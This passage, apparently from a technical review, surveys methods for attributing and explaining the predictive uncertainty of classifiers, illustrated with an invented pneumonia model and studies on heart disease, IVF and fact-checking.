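The disagreement comes from the X-ray's effect at different points in the sequence.

| Findings already included | Entropy before X-ray | Entropy after X-ray | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.468 | -0.372 | 2 of 6 |
| Low oxygen | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.000 | 1 of 6 |
| Cough | 0.998 | 0.749 | -0.249 | 1 of 6 |
| Low oxygen and cough | 0.685 | 0.984 | +0.299 | 2 of 6 |

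Before any findings are known, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 27%, and a clear X-ray makes the prediction more certain by lowering that to 10%. After low oxygen and a cough have raised the probability to 82%, the same X-ray makes the prediction less certain by lowering it towards 50%. When only low oxygen is known, the X-ray lowers the probability from 65% to 35%, which reverses the prediction but leaves the entropy unchanged because both values are equally far from 50%. Removal uses only the last row of the table, while the Shapley value averages all four.

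The two methods therefore support different statements. Removal justifies "without the clear X-ray, the model would have been 82% confident of pneumonia instead of 57%". The three changes from removal add up to 0.580 bits, but this total has no meaning of its own, so the changes can't be read as shares of the uncertainty. Shapley values divide up the 0.144 bits by which Patient B's entropy exceeds that of a patient with no findings. They justify "averaged over all the orders in which the findings could be added, the X-ray lowered the entropy slightly". Shortening this to "the X-ray made the model more certain" would mislead a doctor who has all three findings on the screen. Removal is more useful to that doctor. Neither number is evidence that the X-ray was faulty or needs repeating.

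### Words that lower the confidence

Some methods reuse the ordinary attribution and look at its negative end. Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, did this for text classifiers. They score each word by how much the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat{y}$ drops when the word is left out:

$$S_i = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus i})$$

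A word has a negative score if removing it raises the model's confidence, and Chen and colleagues call such words "uncertain words". In one example, a model predicted with 69% confidence that a film review was positive. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised the confidence to 93%. A second version of the score averages the word's effect over 200 random subsets of the other words, which approximates a Shapley value. Both versions require a calibrated model, so the researchers first rescaled the model's probabilities.

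For Patient B, leaving out one finding at a time gives scores of -0.24 for the X-ray, +0.22 for the cough and +0.36 for oxygen. By these scores, only the X-ray is a source of uncertainty, although removing any of the three lowers the entropy. The two measures differ because the scores track confidence in pneumonia, whereas entropy also falls when the model becomes more certain of the opposite diagnosis.

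Chen and colleagues tested the idea on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, using film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators. Removing the lowest-scoring words raised average confidence. Many of those words supported the other label in other reviews, such as "great" in a review that the model judged negative. The low-scoring words also included negations such as "not" and "no", although these were not among the words that mattered most for either label.

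In the same paper, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, guessed the model's label from the important words with 60% to 87% accuracy, depending on the model, dataset and method. When asked whether removing the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence, they were right 60% to 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels, but the two tasks are hard to compare. The method selects words whose removal should raise confidence, so someone who always answered "yes" might have scored well. The workers' preferences are easier to interpret, with 71% wanting to see the uncertain words as well as the important ones.

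With two classes, the words that make the model uncertain are effectively those in the "reasons against" column of an adaptive explanation. The list of these words can be empty for the same reason that column can.

### Replacing the payoff in Shapley values

Watson and colleagues kept the machinery of Shapley values and changed the quantity that it divides. For a case $x$ with $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

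$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a set of features already included and $v(S)$ is the payoff for that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$, as in the last column of the X-ray table. Ordinary explanation tools define $v(S)$ as the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Watson and colleagues compare several payoffs from information theory, including these:

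$$v_{KL}(S) = -D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$$

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S)$$

$$v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first measure, which comes from earlier work, is how close the probabilities from a partial set of features are to those from the full set, so any feature that moves them toward the full-set probabilities gets credit. The second is the entropy when only the features in $S$ are known. The third is the average entropy over all complete cases that share those features.

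$v_H$ and $v_{H^*}$ sound alike but can differ widely. Suppose a doctor knows everything except the X-ray result, which is equally likely to move the model's probability to 95% or 5%. Without the result, the probability is 50%, so $v_H$ is 1 bit. But either result would make the model quite certain, so $v_{H^*}$ is only 0.29 bits.

Watson and colleagues used $v_{H^*}$ in their experiments. Its Shapley values add up to the entropy of the case minus the average entropy over all cases, so a positive value means that the feature raises the case's uncertainty relative to the average. In one film review, the highest values were in the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". The upper loop of a 9 lowered a network's uncertainty when it had to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, and the odd angle of one 8 raised it when theتم task was to tell 3s from 8s.

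Removing a finding is easy in the invented classifier because it adds up contributions. Most models, though, need a value for every input, so software fills the gaps with values sampled from other cases, and the scores depend on how it samples them. The number of subsets is also a problem, since 40 features give over 500 billion. Very small and very large subsets have the most weight in the formula, so just over 0.1% of the subsets can cover half the total weight, but covering 90% takes more than half of all subsets.

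### Searching for a more certain version of the case

Instead of scoring features, software can search for a similar case about which the model would be more certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed the *latent counterfactual method*. (They named it CLUE, an acronym that Sun and colleagues reused in 2025 for a way of writing explanations of uncertainty.) It depends on a second model, a generative one, which learns to compress each case into a short list of numbers $z$ and to rebuild a realistic case $g(z)$ from them. Starting from the uncertain case $x_0$, the software adjusts $z$ to reduce two things at once, the classifier's uncertainty and the distance from the original. In simplified form, it minimises

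$$H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(g(z), x_0\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily distance counts. Searching among the compressed numbers instead of the raw inputs keeps the result plausible. A direct search on an image could lower the uncertainty with a scatter of altered pixels that no camera would produce. The difference between the original and the new case then indicates which features made the model uncertain.

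In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing these counterfactuals. This suggests that they understood the model better, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions.

There is usually more than one change that would make the model more certain about a case. If Patient B's X-ray showed a shadow, the case would match Patient A's, with a 95% probability of pneumonia. If Patient B's oxygen were normal instead, the probability would be 21%, assuming that normal oxygen contributes nothing. A single counterfactual would show the doctor only one of these changes. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore generates a set of different counterfactuals, all within a fixed distance of the original case. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) adds a version that optimises directly for variety and another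 that summarises the changes for developers who want to audit a model. Le and colleagues have applied counterfactuals to confidence scores.

A counterfactual shows what would have to change, but it doesn't measure how much each change matters. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, turned it into scores with a path integral. They start from a baseline image and change it gradually into the image they want to explain. At each small step they calculate how much every pixel's change affects the entropy, and then they add up the effects:

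$$\text{attr}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial \delta_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\delta(\alpha)$ is the image at point $\alpha$ on the path from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the original ($\alpha = 1$). The scores add up to the difference in entropy between these two images.

A common version, integrated gradients, starts from a black image, called the baseline, and brightens it evenly until it becomes the original. This can already be informative. When a classifier was uncertain whether a pet in a photo was a dog or a cat, the leash and the human hand got high scores. But a black baseline gives black pixels no importance, and the half-dark images along the way are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Perez and colleagues instead search for a realistic baseline that the classifier puts in the same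 class as the original with almost no uncertainty. They draw the path through a generative model's compressed space, so the images along it also look realistic. Because the baseline has close to zero entropy, the scores add up to nearly all the entropy of the original.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Patient A, who has the same predicted diagnosis as Patient B and 0.30 bits of entropy, would be a rough baseline for Patient B. Only their X-rays differ, so the X-ray would receive the whole difference of about +0.69 bits, and low oxygen and cough would receive zero. When the baseline was a patient with no findings, the same X-ray had a Shapley value of -0.066. A display of these scores should therefore state the comparison, for example "compared with a similar patient whom the model would confidently diagnose with pneumonia".

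### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several versions of a classifier can agree that a feature matters and disagree about how much. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use this disagreement as the explanation. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the outputs $y_m$ of $M$ versions:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m - \bar{y})^2$$

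Bley and colleagues calculate an ordinary feature attribution for each version of the model, then the covariance of those attributions across the versions. The result is a table with one row and one column for each feature. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature's attribution. The other entries are covariances between the attributions of two features, which is why they speak of second-order effects. If each version's attributions add up to its output, all the entries in the table add up to $s^2$, the variance of the outputs across the versions.

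Suppose two versions of the pneumonia classifier give Patient B's low oxygen +1.2 and +2.0, and the clear X-ray -0.8 and -1.6, but agree on everything else. Both arrive at log-odds of 0.3, so their outputs have no variance. The covariance table is

| | Low oxygen | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.16 | -0.16 |
| Chest X-ray | -0.16 | 0.16 |

and its entries correctly add up to zero. A heatmap has room for only one number per feature, though, so Bley and colleagues tried two ways of condensing the table. Keeping only the diagonal would give each finding 0.16, even though there is no uncertainty to explain. It can also never identify a feature that reduces the uncertainty, because a variance cannot be negative. Adding up each column gives both findings zero, which is right in this example.

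Pairs of features can reveal sources of uncertainty that are harder to see in single-feature scores. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to predict German electricity prices and examined three days in February 2020 when a storm produced extremely high wind power. Around midnight, much of the networks' disagreement came from the combination of high renewable production and low demand. The researchers concluded that the difference between demand and renewable production was a main driver of the uncertainty.

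Researchers usually treat the variance of attributions across an ensemble as uncertainty in the *explanation*. Schiller and colleagues point out that this variance matches an uncertainty attribution only if the attribution method is linear in the model's output and its scores add up to that output. LIME and sampled Shapley values involve random sampling, so their scores vary even between runs on one fixed model. Some of their variance across an ensemble therefore comes from the sampling rather than the classifier.

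### Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty

An attribution is more useful if it also shows which kind of uncertainty each feature causes. In an ensemble, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions measures data uncertainty, and the rest of the combined prediction's entropy measures model uncertainty. Software can split each feature's effect on the entropy in the same way.

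Suppose two versions of the model give Patient B's clear X-ray values of -0.2 and -2.2 instead of -1.2, and are otherwise the same. Their probabilities of pneumonia are 79% and 33%. The total entropy is 0.990 bits, made up of 0.833 bits of data uncertainty and 0.157 bits of model uncertainty. Without the X-ray, both versions give 82%, so there are 0.685 bits of data uncertainty and no model uncertainty. The X-ray therefore adds 0.305 bits, of which 0.148 are data uncertainty and 0.157 are model uncertainty. About half of its effect comes from the difference between the values the two versions give a clear X-ray for such patients. More records might resolve that difference.

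| Method | What it produces | Does it separate the two kinds? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain words (Chen and colleagues) | Words that lower confidence in the prediction | No, it uses one model's confidence |
| Shapley values of entropy (Watson and colleagues) | Scores that add up to the case's entropy minus the average | Yes, with an ensemble |
| Latent counterfactual (Antorán and colleagues) | A similar case with less uncertainty | Only if the search targets one kind |
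| Path integral (Perez and colleagues) | Scores that add up to nearly all the entropy | Yes, with several versions of the model |
| Covariance (Bley and colleagues) | Scores for features and pairs that add up to the variance | No, it covers only disagreement between versions |

When every version of the model gives Patient B 57%, the covariance method has nothing to attribute, even though the entropy is 0.98 bits. Methods that separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty calculate a feature's score for model uncertainty by subtracting its score for data uncertainty from its total score. Watson and colleagues keep this split because it is widely used, though they note that other researchers have recently challenged whether total uncertainty divides so neatly.

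### How researchers test uncertainty attributions

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's uncertainty to compare the scores with, so most tests are indirect. A common test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how quickly the uncertainty falls, with a faster fall indicating a better attribution.

Perez and colleagues ran such a test on images by blurring the pixels with the highest scores. For smile detection in photos of faces, blurring the top 5% of pixels removed 32% of the entropy when their method ranked the pixels. The figure was 18% for integrated gradients with a counterfactual baseline, 8% with the ordinary baseline, and 3% for the latent counterfactual method. With handwritten digits, integrated gradients with a counterfactual baseline did as well as the new method, so a good baseline seems to matter more than an elaborate path when the images are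 simple. The latent counterfactual method scored low partly because it is meant to produce a realistic alternative image, while the test used a ranking of pixels taken from the difference between two images.

Bley and colleagues tested ways of attributing uncertainty to features on seven tabular datasets, using ensembles of ten networks. They replaced features in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty, where lower is better. Their covariance method with layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.269 when they kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix and 0.284 when they summed its columns. Applying relevance propagation directly to the variance gave 0.288, and sampled Shapley values gave 0.303. The diagonal did best even though it leaves out part of the uncertainty. They suggest that the effects of feature pairs are hard to assign to single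 features and stop holding as the test moves further from the original case.

A more direct test is to create a known cause of uncertainty and check whether the explanation identifies it. Watson and colleagues simulated data in which five features determined an outcome's average and five others determined how much it varied. The features that affected only the variation had Shapley values clustered around zero for the prediction, and those that affected only the average had values clustered around zero for the variance. In another experiment, they added noise to one feature in each of four public datasets, and that feature's scores became large. Bley and colleagues trained networks to classify faces as male or female using only photos of people without glasses. Glasses then accounted for much of the uncertainty in some test photos. Further training on people with glasses reduced that uncertainty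 and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%.

These tests used different data and different measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Schiller and colleagues therefore applied eight measures to the same set of methods in 2026. They used the covariance approach, kept only the diagonal, and varied both the attribution method and the way of producing the ensemble. One way was dropout, which switches off random neurons at each run, and the other was dropconnect, which switches off random connections. Their tasks were predicting wine quality from 11 chemical measurements and recognising handwritten digits, with 100 test cases in each of five rounds. Some of the results for wine with dropout were:

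| Measure | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking when repeated (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Uncertainty after removing top features (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Rise in rank of a feature made abnormal (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | -0.498 | -2.012 |
| Spread of scores over features (lower is more compact) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |

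Sampled Shapley values and LIME did badly, as Schiller and colleagues had expected from the theory. Repeating the calculation with a different random seed produced an almost unrelated ranking. Both methods divided the uncertainty almost evenly among the 11 features, with a spread close to the maximum of about 2.40. When the researchers gave one measurement an abnormal value, its rank fell on average. These results rule out the shortcut of running LIME on every member of an ensemble and reporting the variance. They don't count against Watson and colleagues' Shapley values of entropy, which Schiller and colleagues did not test.

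The removal test, the field's usual measure, barely separated the good methods from the bad ones. Removing a feature means replacing its value, and the replacement can create an unusual input that makes the model uncertain for a new reason. On the digit images, the test's ranking of the methods also varied from image to image.

Other measures had problems too. Inverting the colours of patches in the digit images should have raised those patches in the ranking, but they fell in the ranking under every method, and the researchers could not determine whether the attributions or the test was at fault. The study's new measure compares each attribution with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network. It was meant to capture the same quality as the abnormal-value test, but the two were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is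 enough, and they describe their experiments on two datasets as illustrations of the framework. They did not test whether any of the measures matches people's judgement of a useful explanation, and leave that for future work.

### When the scores themselves are unstable

LIME and sampled Shapley values are also unstable when they explain a model's predictions rather than its uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) ran attribution methods repeatedly on the same case and classifier. One dataset had 768 medical records with eight features for predicting diabetes, and the other had 200,000 artificial cases with 100 features. The paper scored how much the ranking of features changed between runs, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no agreement). On the diabetes data, LIME scored 0.16 and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values,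 scored 0.06. On the artificial data, they scored 0.57 and 0.99. KernelSHAP's confidence intervals on the artificial data were about $10^{44}$ wide, which looks more like a numerical failure than ordinary sampling noise.

Important features had scores no more stable than those of unimportant ones. The correlation between a feature's importance and the instability of its score was only 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the artificial data. For some cases, however, which Madaan and colleagues call "stable instances", the ranking hardly changed between runs. An interface could therefore run the explanation several times and name a main cause of uncertainty only when the same feature keeps coming first.

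Another option is a model that needs no separate explanation software. In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) use a Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules that people can read. They use it to explain both the prediction and its uncertainty, and they present the benefit to decision-makers as a hypothesis.

### Inputs measured with error

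All the attributions so far assume that the inputs are exact. Suppose the +1.6 for Patient B's low oxygen comes from a reading of 90%, with the model adding 0.2 for each percentage point below 98%. If the sensor is accurate to within two points, the attribution is 1.6 ± 0.4 and the probability of pneumonia could range from 48% to 67%, so the model might even predict the other outcome. A second reading would narrow that range, but neither the entropy nor the disagreement within an ensemble accounts for the sensor's error.

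Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, compared two ways of handling uncertain inputs. The first draws many possible true values for the uncertain input, recalculates the attribution for each, and shows the resulting distribution on the feature's bar. The second, suppression, penalises weight on poorly measured inputs, so their bars shrink and some of the attribution shifts to other inputs. In their example, a model rates the quality of a wine whose alcohol measurement is uncertain by one percentage point. Suppression cut alcohol's attribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and raised sulphur dioxide's from +0.9 to +1.4. The researchers also combined the two methods by suppressing first and then showing the remaining error.

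Wang and colleagues compared these displays with an ordinary attribution in interviews and in a controlled experiment in which each participant used more than one display. Showing the error helped people understand the system, but it slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. People with a higher tolerance for uncertainty made decisions closer to the system's when they saw the error. Suppressing the error improved decisions and raised trust and confidence. The researchers recommend moderate suppression and point out that some people avoid or ignore uncertainty when they see it.

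Suppression is easier to defend when Wang and colleagues retrain the model itself to depend less on the noisy input, because the shorter bar is then accurate. Their other method leaves the model alone and adjusts only the explanation. In a simulation, the adjusted explanation matched the model better on average over the values the noisy input might really have. But the model still uses the reading it was given, and for Patient B a shorter oxygen bar would draw attention away from the measurement that most needs repeating. Wang and colleagues partly address this by telling users that a feature's value is uncertain and letting them switch back to the original bars. In a hospital, it would probably help more to put an instruction beside the bar, such as "oxygen reading accurate to ±2 points; measure again".

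## How can a confident and an uncertain prediction be put into sentences?

A written explanation of a prediction can have up to six parts.

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | The category with the highest probability |
| Strength | The model's confidence, after a check of its calibration |
| Reasons for | Features that raised the probability of that outcome |
| Reasons against | Features that lowered it |
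| Cause of the uncertainty | Uncertainty attribution, an ensemble, or the known error of a measurement |
| What to check next | Knowledge of the field |

Software can produce the first five parts from the model, its test results and the accuracy of the instruments. The last needs someone who knows medicine, because a classifier that uses three findings provides no information about the value of a fourth.

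### Explanations for the two patients

The explanation for Patient A might be:

> The model predicts pneumonia, with a probability of 95%. Of every 100 predictions it made this confidently in testing, about 95 were right and 5 were wrong. Low oxygen, the shadow on the chest X-ray and the cough all raised the probability. None of the findings lowered it. The model does not use temperature, blood tests or medical history.

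For Patient B, it might be:

> The model gives pneumonia a probability of 57%, which makes it slightly more likely than not. In testing, about 57 of every 100 predictions with this probability were right and 43 were wrong. Low oxygen and the cough raised the probability, but the clear chest X-ray lowered it from 82% to 57%. The model does not use temperature, blood tests or medical history, which may help to tell pneumonia from other causes of these symptoms.

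The text says "slightly favours" because readers might otherwise take 57% for a middling score. The counts for both patients include right and wrong predictions. Giving only the successes for Patient A and only the failures for Patient B would exaggerate the difference between them.

Only Patient B's explanation gives a cause for the uncertainty. A similar sentence would be true of Patient A, whose probability would also be 82% without the X-ray, but it would draw attention to a problem the prediction doesn't have. Both explanations list information the model doesn't use, which suggests what to check next for Patient B. The list is the only protection against a confident error for Patient A, because all the findings the model did use support pneumonia.

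The sentence about the cause should change if the cause does, even when the probability is still 57%.

| Cause | Possible sentence | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting findings | "The model treats low oxygen as evidence for pneumonia and the clear X-ray as evidence against it." | A different kind of test |
| Few similar records | "The training data included only six patients with low oxygen and a clear X-ray." | Give the prediction less weight; collect more records |
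| Imprecise measurement | "The oxygen reading is accurate only to within two points." | Measure again |

### A tempting sentence that goes too far

The attribution does not justify ending Patient B's explanation with "A repeat X-ray would settle the diagnosis." Removing the X-ray changes the model's uncertainty more than removing any other finding, but this only describes how the model responds to the X-ray result. The model contains no information about how often X-rays miss pneumonia or how often a shadow has another cause.

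The model supports a more modest sentence: "The model's probability would rise from 57% to 95% if a repeat X-ray showed a shadow, and would stay at 57% if the X-ray was clear." Whether to repeat the X-ray is then a medical decision.

*Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) argues that, for a model that predicts heart disease, listing the features behind one patient's prediction provides no causal or counterfactual reasoning. Such an explanation doesn't tell the patient how to change the prediction or when the model doesn't apply.

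The word "because" needs similar care. "The model predicts pneumonia because oxygen is low" is accurate, but "the patient has pneumonia because oxygen is low" reverses cause and effect.

### Percentages, counts and hedges

The example explanations give the strength of the prediction as a percentage and as a count. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) tested whether the format matters. They asked 86 crowdworkers to imagine living in a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict coronary heart disease. The AI was a small decision tree trained on data from an Australian health study.

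Each participant read four patient descriptions. For each one, they guessed whether the patient was at risk, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and rated how likely they were to accept the prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. They then learned how confident the AI was and gave a second rating. Some participants saw only a percentage ("the AI is 90% confident"), while others saw the percentage with a count, such as 180 correct predictions out of 200 similar residents. A third group saw the percentage first and then the version with the count. The researchers set the confidence at 90% or 65% and the number of similar residents at 200 or 20, rather than taking these values from the tree's real performance.

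| Average change in acceptance | Groups that saw one format | Group that saw both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| 65% confidence | -0.25 | -0.51 |
| Percentage alone | +0.15 | -0.14 |
| Percentage with count | +0.10 | +0.16 |

The level of confidence caused the change in acceptance. The format made no detectable difference between the groups that saw only one format (p = .71), and the difference in the group that saw both was not quite significant (p = .06). People's self-rated skill with numbers had no significant effect either.

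Acceptance fell when the stated confidence was 65%, even though such a prediction is more likely to be right than wrong. Zukerman and Maruf suggest that people may need to see high confidence before they become more willing to accept a prediction. Another possibility is that the explanation alone had made the AI seem more than 65% sure.

Before people saw any number, their acceptance of the AI's prediction depended a lot on whether it matched their own guess. In the groups that saw one format, average acceptance was 5.85 when the AI agreed with the participant's guess and 4.00 when it disagreed. That gap is more than twice the 0.75-point difference between the effects of 90% and 65% confidence.

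When people could compare the formats and were asked which one would help them make a better decision, they chose the count in 90 of 116 responses and the percentage alone in 10. The version with the count was longer and also included the percentage, so people may just have preferred more information. The experiment measured acceptance and opinions, so it can't show whether either format led to more correct decisions.

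A count shows how precise an accuracy estimate is, which a percentage alone does not. Both 180 correct predictions out of 200 and 18 out of 20 are 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 85% to 93% in the first case and from about 70% to 97% in the second. Participants who saw only the version with the count became more willing to accept predictions based on 200 residents (+0.43) and less willing to accept those based on 20 (-0.23). But the experiment used only four of the eight possible combinations of outcome, confidence and group size, so the effect of group size is hard to separate from that of the particular cases.

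The designer must also define the group being counted. "Residents like you" meant people with the same age, blood pressure and triglycerides. In the explanations for Patients A and B, the group is all predictions made with similar confidence, whatever the patients' symptoms. The two groups could give different counts, and the phrase "patients like this one" could describe either.

A *hedge*, a phrase that weakens a statement, is a shorter way to show how strong a prediction is. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…", "I am not entirely certain that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Microsoft says these phrases may reduce overreliance, but such measures can also backfire, so designers should test them with the system's actual users.

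Of the three phrases, the first is specific enough to check against the model's record, while "not entirely certain" is true of both Patient A and Patient B. None of the three gives a reason for the doubt. A system that uses hedges should at least base them on the calculated probability, so that Patient A's prediction doesn't sound as doubtful as Patient B's.

### Questions about information the model doesn't use

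Patients may need a different explanation than doctors do. Sivaprasad and Reiter identify several problems in explaining risk models to patients, using a decision tree that predicts heart disease within ten years.

The tree was right for 92% of 456 test cases. That figure counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, and the same figure applies to every patient, although some predictions are based on far more data than others. One "low risk" prediction was based on 1,519 people and another on 19. A patient would need to know which group they were in. Sivaprasad and Reiter point out that the usual words for the two ideas, "precision" and "confidence", are easily confused.

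They measure confidence with the p-value from a statistical test, where 0 stands for 100% confidence. But a p-value isn't the probability that a prediction is wrong, so reading "100% confidence" would mislead a patient. They accept that the number is difficult to convey to patients and mention the common practice of converting such values into words.

Another problem has been called "unknown knowns". A patient with a family history of heart disease would want to know whether the prediction still applied to them, but nothing calculated from the model's inputs can answer that, because the heart disease data contained no genetic information.

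Sivaprasad and Reiter did not test their heart disease examples with patients, but they examined feedback on a real tool that estimates the chance of a live birth after IVF. Of the 37 patients who responded, 24% did not understand their results. A follow-up, *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025), covered 62 responses, 48 of them from patients. Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the tool had not considered something about the person. One woman with severe endometriosis assumed her true chance was lower than the tool's estimate. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live birth, and the tool didn't tell users this.

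Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four answers to such questions. For the pneumonia model, a patient with asthma might need any one of these:

| Why the factor is missing | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it made no difference | "We checked asthma, and it did not change the model's predictions." |
| Earlier research had ruled it out | "Earlier studies found that asthma does not help to predict pneumonia." |
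| It matters, but the data contain few such cases | "Asthma can affect the result, and the model has seen few patients who have it." |
| The model was built without it | "The model does not consider asthma, and we do not know how it would change the result." |

The prediction can be kept if the answer is one of the first two, but any other answer means it may not apply to the patient, however high the displayed confidence.

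Asking people whether they understood the wording is a poor way to test it. In a survey for the follow-up, 11 people rated their understanding of the IVF tool's results and then answered questions about them. Those who thought they understood more tended to score slightly worse (correlation -0.4) but trust the tool more (0.75). Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but a designer who relied on the ratings alone would have missed this mismatch.

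### Explaining conflicts between texts

In fact-checking, the inputs are passages of text, so an explanation has no short list of findings to cite. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, which finds the passages that conflict and writes an explanation based on them.

Suppose the claim is "vitamin D prevents colds". One piece of evidence reports fewer colds among people who took it, and another reports no difference.

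1. **Measure the uncertainty.** A language model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE calculates the predictive entropy. With probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, it is 1.51 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes.
2. **Find related phrases.** CLUE compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the two pieces of evidence with each other. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the processing of one word draws on another. From the final layer, it selects the attention head (one of many components that calculate these weights) that matters most to the verdict. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked words into pairs of phrases, such as "prevents colds" and "no difference".
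3. **Label each pair.** A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, decides whether the two phrases agree, disagree or are unrelated.
4. **Write the explanation.** The three highest-scoring pairs and their labels go into a prompt, and the first model gives its verdict and explains how they affect its confidence. In a second version of CLUE, the software also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on all words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and then rescales the weights.

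For the vitamin D claim, the result might be "One trial found fewer colds, which supports the claim, but another found no difference, so the verdict is uncertain."

The method needs access to the model's internal weights, so it can't run on a model available only through a company's interface. It also covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be uncertain for other reasons, such as missing evidence or gaps in its knowledge.

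### How faithful are these explanations?

An explanation can mention a real conflict that had little to do with the model's uncertainty. To test for this, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the claims and evidence, one at a time. They measured how much each word changed the entropy and checked whether the new explanation mentioned it. If an explanation is faithful, it should mention the influential words more often. The score is the correlation between the two:

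$$r = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{s_{\Delta}}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{mentioned}}\; n_{\text{not mentioned}}}{n^2}}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in entropy in each group, $s_{\Delta}$ is the standard deviation of all the changes, and $n$ is the number of insertions. They tested three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters on 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer and DRUID. With 12 insertions per claim, each correlation comes from 7,200 observations. The ranges across the three models were:

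| Method | HealthVer | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | -0.105 to -0.028 | -0.130 to -0.080 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

Models that were simply asked to explain their uncertainty were slightly less likely to mention influential words than uninfluential ones. CLUE reversed this, but the correlations are tiny. The best, 0.102, accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much the inserted words changed the entropy. With 7,200 observations, even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence that the explanations are useful.

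CLUE's advantage may also depend on the model. In an additional experiment on HealthVer with a reasoning model, a prompt alone scored 0.12, which is higher than CLUE's best result in the table. CLUE with steering scored 0.18. The test is indirect, because a random adverb is very different from two studies that contradict each other.

The human ratings are weak evidence too. Twelve people each ranked three explanations for ten claims, and two of the three came from CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first about 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, but random rankings would have put one first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were almost equal, at 1.97 for the prompt alone and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE. The raters also agreed very little. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), 18 of the 20 agreement scores were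 below 0.16. A later trial examined whether such explanations improve decisions.

Errors from the earlier steps can reach the reader. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 phrase pairs and found that GPT-4o had labelled 21 incorrectly, often because a phrase was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D". Thirteen of the 21 mislabelled pairs appeared in the final explanations.

### Templates or generated text?

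The explanations for Patients A and B could come from a template, a fixed text with slots for the outcome, the numbers and the findings. Zukerman and Maruf used the template "Even though [reasons against], the AI predicts [outcome] because [reasons for]". For Patient B, this gives "Even though the chest X-ray is clear, the AI predicts pneumonia because oxygen is low and there is a cough."

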